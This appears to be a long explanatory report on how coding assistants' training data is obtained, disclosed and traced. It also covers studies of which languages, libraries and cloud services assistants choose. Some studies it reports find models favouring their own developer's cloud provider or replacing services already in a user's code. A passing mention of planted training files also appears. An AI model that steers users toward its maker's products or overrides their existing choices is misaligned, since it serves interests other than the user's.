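
Reddit's other suit is against the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Google shows Reddit content in its search results under the two companies' agreement. Reddit alleges that the firms violated the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act by getting around Google's technical protections to copy those results for Perplexity. On 31 July 2026, a Manhattan judge largely declined to dismiss the case (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). The judge dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition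 but let Reddit pursue a conspiracy claim, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*. In early December, a judge also largely refused to release Oxylabs from the suit (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*).

Masnick (2026, *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*) questions whether Reddit has the right to sue over this content, arguing that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. One of the scraping companies has countersued, claiming that Reddit restricts access to its users' content in breach of competition law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims*).

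Only the suit against Anthropic is directly about training. Search results can supply training data, but a search company can also use them to answer a question when a user asks it.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

In 2024, Stack Overflow agreed to give OpenAI access to all its questions and answers through a paid interface called OverflowAPI, for uses that include training, according to the Russian technology news site CNews in *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026). Since then, users have almost stopped posting new questions. The counts below come from the site's public database, as reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*.

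| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The September figure is 99.5% below the peak. Users had asked 808 questions by October 24, a pace of slightly over 1,000 for the month. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

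The number of questions had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT launched, although CNews mainly blames AI for the decline. Many programmers attribute the earlier decline to an unfriendly culture in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates. The number then fell faster, by 84% in the two years after the launch. The timing makes AI assistants a likely cause of this faster decline but does not prove that they caused it.

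Stack Overflow's archive is now far more useful for training than its new posts. If new threads were as long as those in StarCoder2's data, a year of questions at the September rate would add about 10 million tokens, or 0.1% of the Stack Overflow text that StarCoder2 used.

Forums have years of questions about older libraries such as Requests, but will have very few about a library released in 2026. Cornelißen argues that such public material barely appears any more for new frameworks and versions, and says it is an open question whether models can make up for it with documentation and code. The worry is reasonable, but he cites no study that measures the effect on a model.

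Several other sources could substitute for forum posts. Users still report problems in GitHub issues, and maintainers write manuals and examples. Assistants can also look up a new library's documentation during a task. Programmers now ask assistants many of their questions in private chats. The company behind the assistant may be able to train on some of those chats, but developers of other assistants can't, and the next programmer with the same error can't find the answer by searching.

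### Does Reddit change what assistants recommend?

StarCoder2 shows that a model can learn to code well with little or no Reddit text. Its listed sources don't include Reddit, although a few Reddit pages may be among the coding pages that Lozhkov and colleagues took from general web crawls. In 2024, the largest StarCoder2 model matched or beat CodeLlama-34B, a model more than twice its size. But coding benchmarks mostly test whether a program works, so they don't show whether the model would recommend HTTPX or Requests to someone who asked for advice.

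Data mixes, licences and lawsuits don't show how much Reddit itself affects what coding assistants recommend. Simply comparing the libraries that Reddit users praise with those that assistants suggest doesn't show this either, because a library with many fans on Reddit usually has many users on GitHub too, and the model could have learned the same preference from either site.

A better test would be to train two models on the same code and the same total amount of text, but replace the Reddit posts in one model's data with unrelated text. Researchers could then ask both models which library to use for a range of tasks. They would need to ask again after post-training, which can reverse a preference from pretraining. A similar experiment could measure the effect of Stack Overflow, which is at least documented as part of StarCoder2's training data.

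Without such results, the claim that Reddit posts in the training data shape coding recommendations is an inference. It is based on some companies having licensed the posts and on the general tendency of models to reproduce patterns in their data. An assistant's citation of a Reddit thread doesn't show that training data shaped the recommendation, because the thread may have come from a web search.

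## Can outsiders tell what a model was trained on, or which source shaped an answer?

Anyone can download The Stack and look for a particular file, but for most commercial models, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses or is required to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on disclosure, lists training data among the topics they are most opaque about. The European Union and California now require developers to describe their training data.

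### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the requirement took effect. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

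The summary has to cover every stage of training, with different levels of detail for different sources.

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets compiled by others | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already public, otherwise a general description |
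| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | The products it came from |
| Synthetic data, meaning text or images made by AI | The models that made it, with names if they are on the market |

These rules leave large gaps for anyone interested in Reddit or GitHub. If a developer gets Reddit posts from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, the summary has to name Common Crawl but not the sites in it. If the developer licenses the posts from Reddit, it only has to say on the form whether it has licensed any text. The domain list would show `reddit.com` only if the developer's own crawler had collected enough pages there. GitHub would likewise be a single entry on that list, however many repositories the crawler took.

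A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind used for training. If StarCoder2's sources each counted as a separate public dataset, the threshold would be about 27 billion tokens. Its pull requests, GitHub issues and Stack Overflow threads would each fall below that, so a general description of them would be enough.

Developers do not have to disclose how much of each source they used. They report the total amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The form also leaves out material that an assistant retrieves while working, unless the model learns from it. The European Commission acknowledges in a footnote that such material may strongly influence the output, and lets developers describe it voluntarily.

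The most useful requirement for outsiders, the list of domains, is also the least clear. The form calls for "a list" and suggests a downloadable file, but the accompanying notice twice describes this part as a summary in "narrative form". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported early confusion over whether the top 10% applied to each type of content separately or to all of them together.

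### What the developers filed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) covers that model and its later releases. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (23 July 2026) covers Claude Opus 5. A third filing, Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (11 August 2026), covers a model built for coding. All three companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

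| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | "Source code" and technical documentation | "Software code"; crawled open-source software and technical documentation | Repository files, pull requests, commit histories, notebooks and shell scripts |
| GitHub | Not named | Named as a platform that offers datasets | Public repositories named as a source |
| Forums | "Community and general-interest sites" | Not mentioned | Forums, question-and-answer sites and developer communities, none named |
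| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | GitHub public repositories, Wikipedia, Common Crawl |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback; employees' use of internal models | Prompts and context from some Copilot users |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, plus unnamed specialised models | From unnamed models, some of them Anthropic's own | From Microsoft's internal models, including versions of MAI-Thinking-1 |

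The filings confirm that all three models were trained on code. Only Microsoft states that public GitHub repositories were a source. Anthropic probably used them too, since its crawled data included open-source software. However, a dataset downloaded from GitHub does not necessarily contain anyone's repository. OpenAI's "technical repositories" could include GitHub, or could mean archives of scientific papers.

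None of the three mentions Reddit or Stack Overflow. This is weak evidence that the companies didn't use them, because the form lets developers leave out licensors' names, and the companies described the sites they crawled only by type. On the question about commercial licences, OpenAI ticked a box it labelled "Other" instead of "yes" or "no". It said that its partnerships may include rights to display content or access to non-public material, and that it doesn't seek partnerships solely to get public data. Readers can't tell from this answer whether OpenAI's reported Reddit licence contributed anything to GPT-6 Astra.

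OpenAI says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. In its California disclosure, it says data collection began in about 2018. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

Synthetic data makes provenance harder to follow. If GPT-5.6 learned from Stack Overflow to prefer the Requests library and then wrote practice examples for GPT-6 Astra, the preference could pass to the new model without any Stack Overflow post in its training data. The new model's data summary would correctly list GPT-5.6 as the source. AI models can also help decide which human-written code a new model sees. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), which covers an earlier version of the company's coding model, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 helped prepare the data, including by classifying its quality and writing descriptions of public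 code.

### An outside assessment

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab collect and grade these summaries. They and a colleague at Mozilla developed a scoring method with 242 checks, 46 of them on crawled data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from the leading developers.

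By August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries and graded 38, mostly C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. It thought another 20 were missing. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl also didn't say which version, so outsiders couldn't check which pages it contained. The lab noted that Anthropic's summaries had no information on crawled domains even though Reddit was suing the company over scraping.

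More companies have since filed summaries. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, up from its earlier count, with 46 thought to be missing. The newer ones include those for Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4. The lab had also found a summary for Claude Opus 5.5 but had not yet graded it.

The later Anthropic filings are no more useful on crawled data. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, that section scores 24 out of 100 for usefulness in the summaries for Claude Opus 5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft's coding model gets 39, and Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model, gets 100. On synthetic and other data, however, Microsoft's summary scores 0 for usefulness and OpenAI's scores 70. The lab grades only the documents. It can't check whether a clear and complete answer is true for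 closed models, because it has no access to their training files.

The AI Office took its first formal steps in late August by sending information requests to AI companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the office. Those requests concerned missing summaries and did not settle whether describing the types of sites is enough. The lab thinks it is not, while developers can point to the Commission's own phrase about narrative form. But the Commission also tells rights holders in its published FAQ that they will get a list of the top 10% of domains.

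### California's weaker rule

California's Civil Code has required a similar disclosure since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or licensed material, and when the developers collected the data. California has no standard form like the EU's.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in a few paragraphs. It lists only broad kinds of sources, such as public data and synthetic data, and doesn't mention code or name any dataset or website. Anthropic's general notice on how it trains its models lists "programming languages" among the online material it collects but doesn't name GitHub.

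Laws like these can fail even if companies comply. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A programmer who wants to know why an assistant recommends Requests would learn almost nothing from a disclosure that its training data included "source code".

### Copilot's users as a source

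Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from people's work with Copilot to train AI models. This applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out, but not to Copilot Business or Enterprise. GitHub says the data can include prompts, suggestions the user accepted or changed, code around the cursor, comments, file names and the repository's structure. The company had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions and reported that users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, but it published no figures.

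In its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub promises not to train on code "at rest" in private repositories, meaning code that is simply stored on its servers. But if a programmer opens a private file and asks Copilot about it, the code sent with the question can become training data. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft but not with outside model developers for their own training.

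Microsoft's filings show how it used the data. The first, dated 2 June, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect, lists Copilot prompts as a source. Microsoft removed identifying information and used the prompts as tasks for reinforcement learning, rather than training the model to imitate Copilot's original answers. It also used the data to train an internal reward model, which scores answers during training.

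Copilot users influence which tasks the model is trained on, and perhaps which answers score well. This could affect which libraries it recommends without any of the users' code appearing in a public dataset that outsiders could search.

### Matching an answer to a corpus

Disclosure covers a whole training set, while tracing means looking for the material behind a single answer. The simplest method is to search for the same words.

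Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. Its tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches those trillions of tokens within seconds. The tool first sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so it can look up any phrase as easily as a word in a dictionary. It then looks for the longest passages in the model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages with the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows documents that contain them.

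Suppose a model trained on Tom's version of `tide.py` writes the line `return level + swing * cos(phase * minute)`. A search of the training data finds the whole line and attributes it to Tom's repository, although Ruth wrote nearly all of it. If the model names the variable `height` instead of `swing`, the formula is the same, but the long match, which was the best evidence of its origin, breaks into short pieces that could come from many files. The tool also doesn't match across line breaks, so a copied ten-line function produces ten separate results at best.

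A match shows that the text was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show the model wrote the line because of that document. Conversely, a model may recommend HTTPX because of forum threads that share no distinctive phrase with its answer.

Copilot's code referencing also looks for matches, but in an index of public GitHub repositories rather than a model's training set. According to GitHub's documentation, it compares a suggestion and some of the code around it, about 150 characters or more, with this index. GitHub rebuilds the index every few months and finds matches for fewer than 1% of suggestions. The index can include code published after the model's training ended, and it leaves out code from other websites and from repositories deleted before GitHub built it. A match is therefore weaker evidence of what the model learned from than a match in OLMoTrace.

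### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address the question of cause. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document had been missing from training, without training the model again. For a document d and an answer a, a common form is

influence ≈ ∇ln p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ln p(d).

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of a text. If d and a push the weights in the same direction, training on d made a more likely. H describes how firmly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place. One document has less effect when that hold is firmer.

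The invented corpus of 900 Requests files and 100 HTTPX files gives a simple example. Suppose the model has a single weight, the logarithm of the odds of Requests over HTTPX. Then H is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 90. For an HTTPX file and the answer `httpx`, both ∇ terms are −0.9, so the influence is 0.9 × 0.9 / 90, or 0.009. Removing the file should lower the probability of HTTPX by 0.9% of its value, from 10% to 9.91%. Recounting the files gives the same result, 99/999. Removing one Requests file instead should raise the probability to 10.01%, which matches the recount of 100/999.

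Each of the 100 HTTPX files contributed a small, equal amount to this suggestion, so no single file is "the source". The estimates also become less accurate for large groups of files. Adding up the influences of all 100 files gives a prediction that removing them would leave HTTPX at 1%, but the true figure is 0%.

Real models have billions of weights, and H has an entry for every pair of them, so researchers have to approximate it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used an approximation in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to estimate how 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. The models, both from the AI company Cohere, had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

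The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7% and zero. The influential documents for those problems tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code for calculating a slope. The researchers called this procedural knowledge. The same documents also influenced the models' answers to other problems of the same type.

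Code was overrepresented among the documents that most helped or hurt the models' mathematical answers. Stack Exchange pages appeared among the most influential documents more than ten times as often as their share of the data would predict. This is some of the best evidence that a small amount of forum text can matter a lot. But the study covered mathematics, not software libraries, and the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data.

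The results also suggest that searching for matching words will miss much of what shapes an answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which covered Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages often shared words with the answer in small models, but were more often related to it in meaning in large ones.

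Influence scores are estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that for neural networks, the scores often differ from the results of retraining without a given document. They more closely match the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model to give that document less weight. A high score is therefore a good reason to examine a document, for example when looking for planted files behind a harmful suggestion, but it doesn't prove that the answer would have been different without it.

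### Training again without the source

The most direct test is to remove the source, train a second model in the same way, and compare the two. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) did this with code as a whole in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, using models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with training on text alone, including code raised scores on programming tasks twelvefold. It also raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, an effect that a search for matching text could not have revealed.

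Two retraining runs on the same data can produce different models if the order of the data or the random starting weights differ, so researchers need several runs to detect a small effect. They also have to remove every copy of the code, including forks such as Tom's.

Answers are harder to trace when sources overlap. Suppose Reddit and GitHub each contain enough praise of HTTPX to teach a model to recommend it. Removing either source alone would not change the recommendation, but removing both would. A test that removed only Reddit would show that Reddit was not necessary for the preference, but not that the model had learned nothing from it.

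| Method | What it requires | What it can show | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | An answer and a searchable corpus | The same wording exists in that corpus | Only against public code and text, not the real training set |
| Influence estimates | The model's weights and training documents | Which documents probably made an answer more or less likely | No |
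| Retraining | The training data, the training method and a lot of computing power | Whether a behaviour changes without the source | No, only on an open substitute |

If a closed model reproduces a long, unusual passage that was not in its input or on a page it fetched, outsiders can be almost certain that the passage or a copy of it was in the training data. Most suggestions are too short or too ordinary for this test. The companies have the weights and the data, so they could run all three tests.

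### Identical and similar code in court

The difference between copied and merely similar output also matters in law. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a California federal court (*Doe v. GitHub*), alleging that Copilot reproduced their open-source code without their names and licence terms. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts the removal of such information from copyrighted works.

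Judge Jon Tigar dismissed that claim in 2024, holding that it required an identical copy and that the programmers had not shown that Copilot made one. The rationale for such a rule is that someone who makes a different work has not removed anything from the original. If Copilot printed all of Ruth's `tide.py` without her copyright notice, she could argue that the notice had been removed from her file. If it wrote a new function with the same formula but different variable names, that argument would fail under Tigar's reading.

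Under ordinary copyright law, code can infringe without being identical, if someone copied protected parts of another program and the result is substantially similar. But copyright doesn't protect a formula or a method, and two programmers who predict tides will often write similar code independently. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* did not bring an ordinary infringement claim. Their claim that the companies broke open-source licences survived the 2024 ruling.

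Courts have disagreed about whether the rule against removing copyright information applies only to identical copies. Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal this point before the rest of the case was decided, and the Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal in late 2024. A rule limited to identical copies would cover roughly the cases that exact matching can find, while a looser rule would also cover renamed and rearranged code, where it is much harder to prove which file the model learned from.

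## Which languages, libraries and tools do assistants choose, and why?

Models free to choose a programming language usually choose Python. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. On six sets of short programming tasks that named no language, each model used Python for 90–97% of the tasks.

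The researchers then chose five projects for which programmers generally prefer languages other than Python, such as a low-latency trading platform and a library for running tasks in parallel. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs (58%), and JavaScript was the most common in eight. None of the 4,000 responses used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

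The models often recommended different languages from the ones they used. When asked to rank the best languages for each project, they put the language they mostly used first in only 7 of the 40 pairings, and some lists left Python out. For libraries, the recommended and actual rankings agreed to a statistically significant degree in 9 of 40 pairings. Because the models could recommend other languages, ignorance of the alternatives can't fully explain their preference for Python. The mismatch might arise because requests for advice resemble forum posts, but the study did not test this.

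### Libraries

Twist and colleagues studied library choice using 525 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompts asked for an external library without naming one. All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts.

NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Twist and colleagues report that models overused NumPy in up to 45% of cases in the version of their paper published in July 2026. An earlier version gave 48%, which other papers still quote. Both figures count any departure from the reference solution as overuse, although a task can have several good solutions. Each model used only 32–39 different libraries, which the researchers found surprising, but the tasks left little room for variety because the reference solutions used only 34.

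The open-ended projects are better evidence that assistants choose from a narrow range. The table combines results from the projects and the benchmark, and the project results are averages across the eight models.

| Task | Most common choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Web scraper | Requests, 100% of responses | None in common use |
| Web server | Flask, 88% of responses | FastAPI, 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 52% of responses | Ray, 16%; Celery, 0.4% |
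| Tables in the benchmark | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, none |
| Charts in the benchmark | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |

All 800 web scrapers imported Requests, compared with 90% in the invented corpus. The researchers call the alternatives in the last four rows rising libraries that models overlook, because their GitHub star counts were growing faster. Star growth shows interest in a library rather than its suitability. The models also do not always favour the older library, since Celery is six years older than Dask.

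Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI for 48% of its web servers and Flask for 39%, whereas five of the other models used Flask every time. Open models showed less variety, possibly because their default temperature was lower.

### What Claude Code picks for a new project

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested an agent that installs the tools it chooses. The study comes from a company, Amplifying, and includes advice for firms that sell software tools. The researchers created four new projects and gave Claude Code 270 prompts, such as "add user authentication", none of which named a tool. They ran each prompt three times with each of three Anthropic models and could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

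| Category | Most common choice | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | Vercel CI, 6% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Own code, 9% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | Radix UI, 4% |
| Managing an interface's data | Zustand, 65% | Redux, none |
| Email | Resend, 63% | Own code, 22%; SendGrid, 7% |
| Switches for turning features on and off | Own code, 69% | LaunchDarkly, 21% |
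| User login | Own code, 48% | NextAuth.js, 31% |

Claude Code wrote its own solution instead of choosing an existing tool in 12% of the responses with a clear choice. It also rarely or never chose some long-established tools. It mentioned Redux 23 times but never as its main choice, and it chose Jest, a JavaScript testing library, in only 4% of testing responses.

Newer models tended to pick newer tools. When asked for a database library in one JavaScript project, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma, from 2019, in 79% of cases and Drizzle, from 2022, in the rest. Opus 4.5 picked Drizzle 60% of the time and Opus 4.6 always did. These percentages come from at most 15 responses per model. Sonnet and Opus are different lines of models, so comparing the two Opus models is fairer.

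Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether a tool was chosen because it was better or because it appeared more often in the training data. They tested few prompts, mostly for JavaScript and Python. Each project's existing code also determined some choices, such as FastAPI for a project already built on it. Ong and Vikati used Claude Code to extract the choices from its own responses, which could bias the results.

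The study covers models from early 2026. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) includes OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, but it examines how agents use a library they are given rather than which one they choose. When a minimal prompt told agents to use the library and write little code, they did not open the library in 24% of trials. More capable models used it more.

### Cloud providers

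Choosing a cloud service can tie a programmer to one company's prices and make switching expensive. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 30 kinds of task that need an outside service or library.

The study measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 if it nearly always uses the same one. The median was 0.80, the value a model would get if one provider appeared in 90% of its answers and nine others split the remaining 10% equally. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers.

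The models replaced a service that the user's code already used in 2% of about 571,000 responses, mostly when the researchers had asked for debugging or a translation into another programming language. Telling the models to keep the named service reduced the rate from about 30% to 10% on a smaller set of prompts, chosen partly because they had triggered replacements. Asking the models to be fair and objective did not make their choice of services in new code less concentrated.

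Zhang and colleagues did not test systematically whether models favour their own developer's services. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, did, using ten models with links to a cloud provider and three without. The linked models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. For each task, the researchers calculated

bias = linked model's use of its provider − unlinked models' use of that provider.

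If a Google model uses Google in 60% of its answers and the unlinked models do so in 45%, the bias is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of Google's popularity that all the models share, though the unlinked models may also have learned from different data.

Six of the ten linked models showed a statistically significant bias of up to 18.8 points when they simply answered a prompt. When models worked as agents, the largest bias was 39.2 points. If an agent's first file used the linked provider, later files for unrelated tasks often used it too, in up to 90% of cases. The first choice may not have caused the later ones, because a model that favours one provider everywhere would produce the same pattern. Using one provider throughout can also be sensible, since the programmer has only one account to manage.

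The study did not examine why the bias exists. A model developer might train on more of its own documentation, or its post-training tasks might use its own services. Either could produce the bias without any decision to promote a product.

### Existing projects

Most of these tests started with an empty or nearly empty project, but much professional work involves code whose libraries have already been chosen. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, made to 1,832 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars each.

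The agents added an import in 29.5% of the pull requests but a new dependency (a library the project did not already list) in only 1.3%. They imported 3,988 different external libraries across four languages. Twist and Zhang contrast this with the narrow choices models make outside real projects, and suggest that a project's context encourages variety. It may also be that the repositories are varied and the agents mostly use what is already there.

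In Python, 125 pull requests imported Requests and 53 imported HTTPX. This split is far more balanced than among the 800 web scrapers, which all used Requests, although the tasks and models also differed.

### How far does popularity explain these choices?

Researchers often attribute a model's preference for a tool to how common that tool is in its training data. None of the studies below counted how often each tool appeared in the data of the models they tested. They used other measures of popularity or did not measure it.

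| Study | Measure of popularity |
|---|---|
| Di Sipio and colleagues | Number of projects in a GitHub dataset that use each Java library |
| Gu and colleagues | A public ranking of languages, numbers of GitHub repositories and stars |
| Twist and colleagues | Growth in GitHub stars |
| Zhang and colleagues | Providers' market shares |
| Catal and colleagues | None, but unlinked models serve as a comparison |
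| Ong and Vikati | None |

Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, measured actual use most directly. They gave small Llama models a description of a Java project and asked them to recommend suitable libraries but avoid popular ones. In the simplest setup, the models recommended only 26% of the libraries in the catalogue. With a newer model, extra training and a penalty for popular libraries, coverage rose to 55%, but the models still missed most of the libraries that the projects used. A library's popularity in this dataset may differ from its popularity in Llama's training data.

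Several results are hard to explain by overall frequency in the training data. Among the 32 popular languages used for The Stack v2's training set, Python made up about a tenth of the data, yet all eight models that Twist and colleagues studied used it for at least 90% of the short tasks. Commercial training sets may contain more Python, and Python could also be much more common in texts that resemble the prompt than in the data overall. Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favour Python when they assemble their data or during post-training.

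The models also used Microsoft Azure far less than its market share would suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Azure 23%. In the models' code for hosting software in the cloud, Amazon appeared more than 30% of the time but Azure only 2%. But revenue is only a rough guide to how much public code uses a service, because large companies may keep most of their Azure code private. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which makes a comparison with the commercial market even less exact.

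The shift from Prisma to Drizzle is easier to reconcile with the training data. Drizzle could have fewer examples overall but be more common in recent code, so training on newer files could make models more likely to choose it. Post-training could have the same effect.

### Are models better at using popular tools?

A model may also choose popular tools because it uses them more successfully. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from the programming practice site LeetCode in each of nine languages. The table shows how often two of the models passed the site's tests on the first attempt.

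| Language | GitHub repositories with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 80% | 68% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79% | 69% |
| Go | 45,000 | 77% | 50% |
| C | 42,000 | 68% | 59% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71% | 52% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24% | 1% |
| Racket | 450 | 21% | 17% |

A language's popularity makes little difference to DeepSeek-V3's performance unless the language is rare. The model does only three percentage points better in Python than in Go, although Python has four times as many repositories. In Erlang, nearly two-thirds of its failures were programs that did not compile, which suggests that its training data included too little Erlang for it to write valid code reliably. Memorised answers may also explain some of the gap between popular and rare languages, because people post LeetCode solutions online, probably mostly in the popular ones.

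Gu and colleagues also asked assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to build 17 applications with six combinations of frameworks (libraries that supply a program's basic structure). Established combinations often worked within one to three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, the assistants often needed more than five attempts or failed entirely, even though these frameworks have about as many GitHub stars as Django, which worked well. Stars are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can use a framework.

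These experiments specified the language or framework, so they measured how well models used it rather than whether they would choose it. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found similar gaps for libraries. A model could use one library much better than another with similar functions, and which one it used better could vary between models. People may gradually move to the tools their assistant handles well, even if it never recommends them.

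Post-training often rewards code that passes tests, so it could turn this difference in skill into a preference. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's choices before and after post-training, but none of these studies made that comparison.

### Instructions, context and unstated choices

A coding assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that the product adds to each request, may also influence its choices, but Twist and colleagues found strong preferences in models they tested without one. Ong and Vikati tested Claude Code with its normal instructions, so they can't separate the effect of those instructions from that of the model.

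*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a plan for an experiment on instructions stored in a project's files. In one part, two agents would receive an instruction to use an external library, without being told which. The test would be whether more than half of their choices went to the same library.

In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) changed the language and library preferences of three open models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal values when it worked with one language or library and when it worked with another, then added that difference to those values as the model wrote. This made the chosen option much more common, often even when the prompt requested the other one. The result suggests that such preferences have a fairly simple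 internal form, but it doesn't show which stage of training created them.

A project's existing code more clearly influences what assistants choose. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested heavily favoured certain providers in new code but replaced a provider already in the user's code only 2% of the time. Claude Code recommended the hosting service Vercel for every JavaScript web project in which it made a clear choice, but mostly recommended Railway for the Python one.

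The effect of a default also depends on how much the programmer leaves unspecified. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. Many contained a random seed, a number that makes random steps repeatable. A popular choice is 42, because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT launched in late 2022 to 92% in May 2026.

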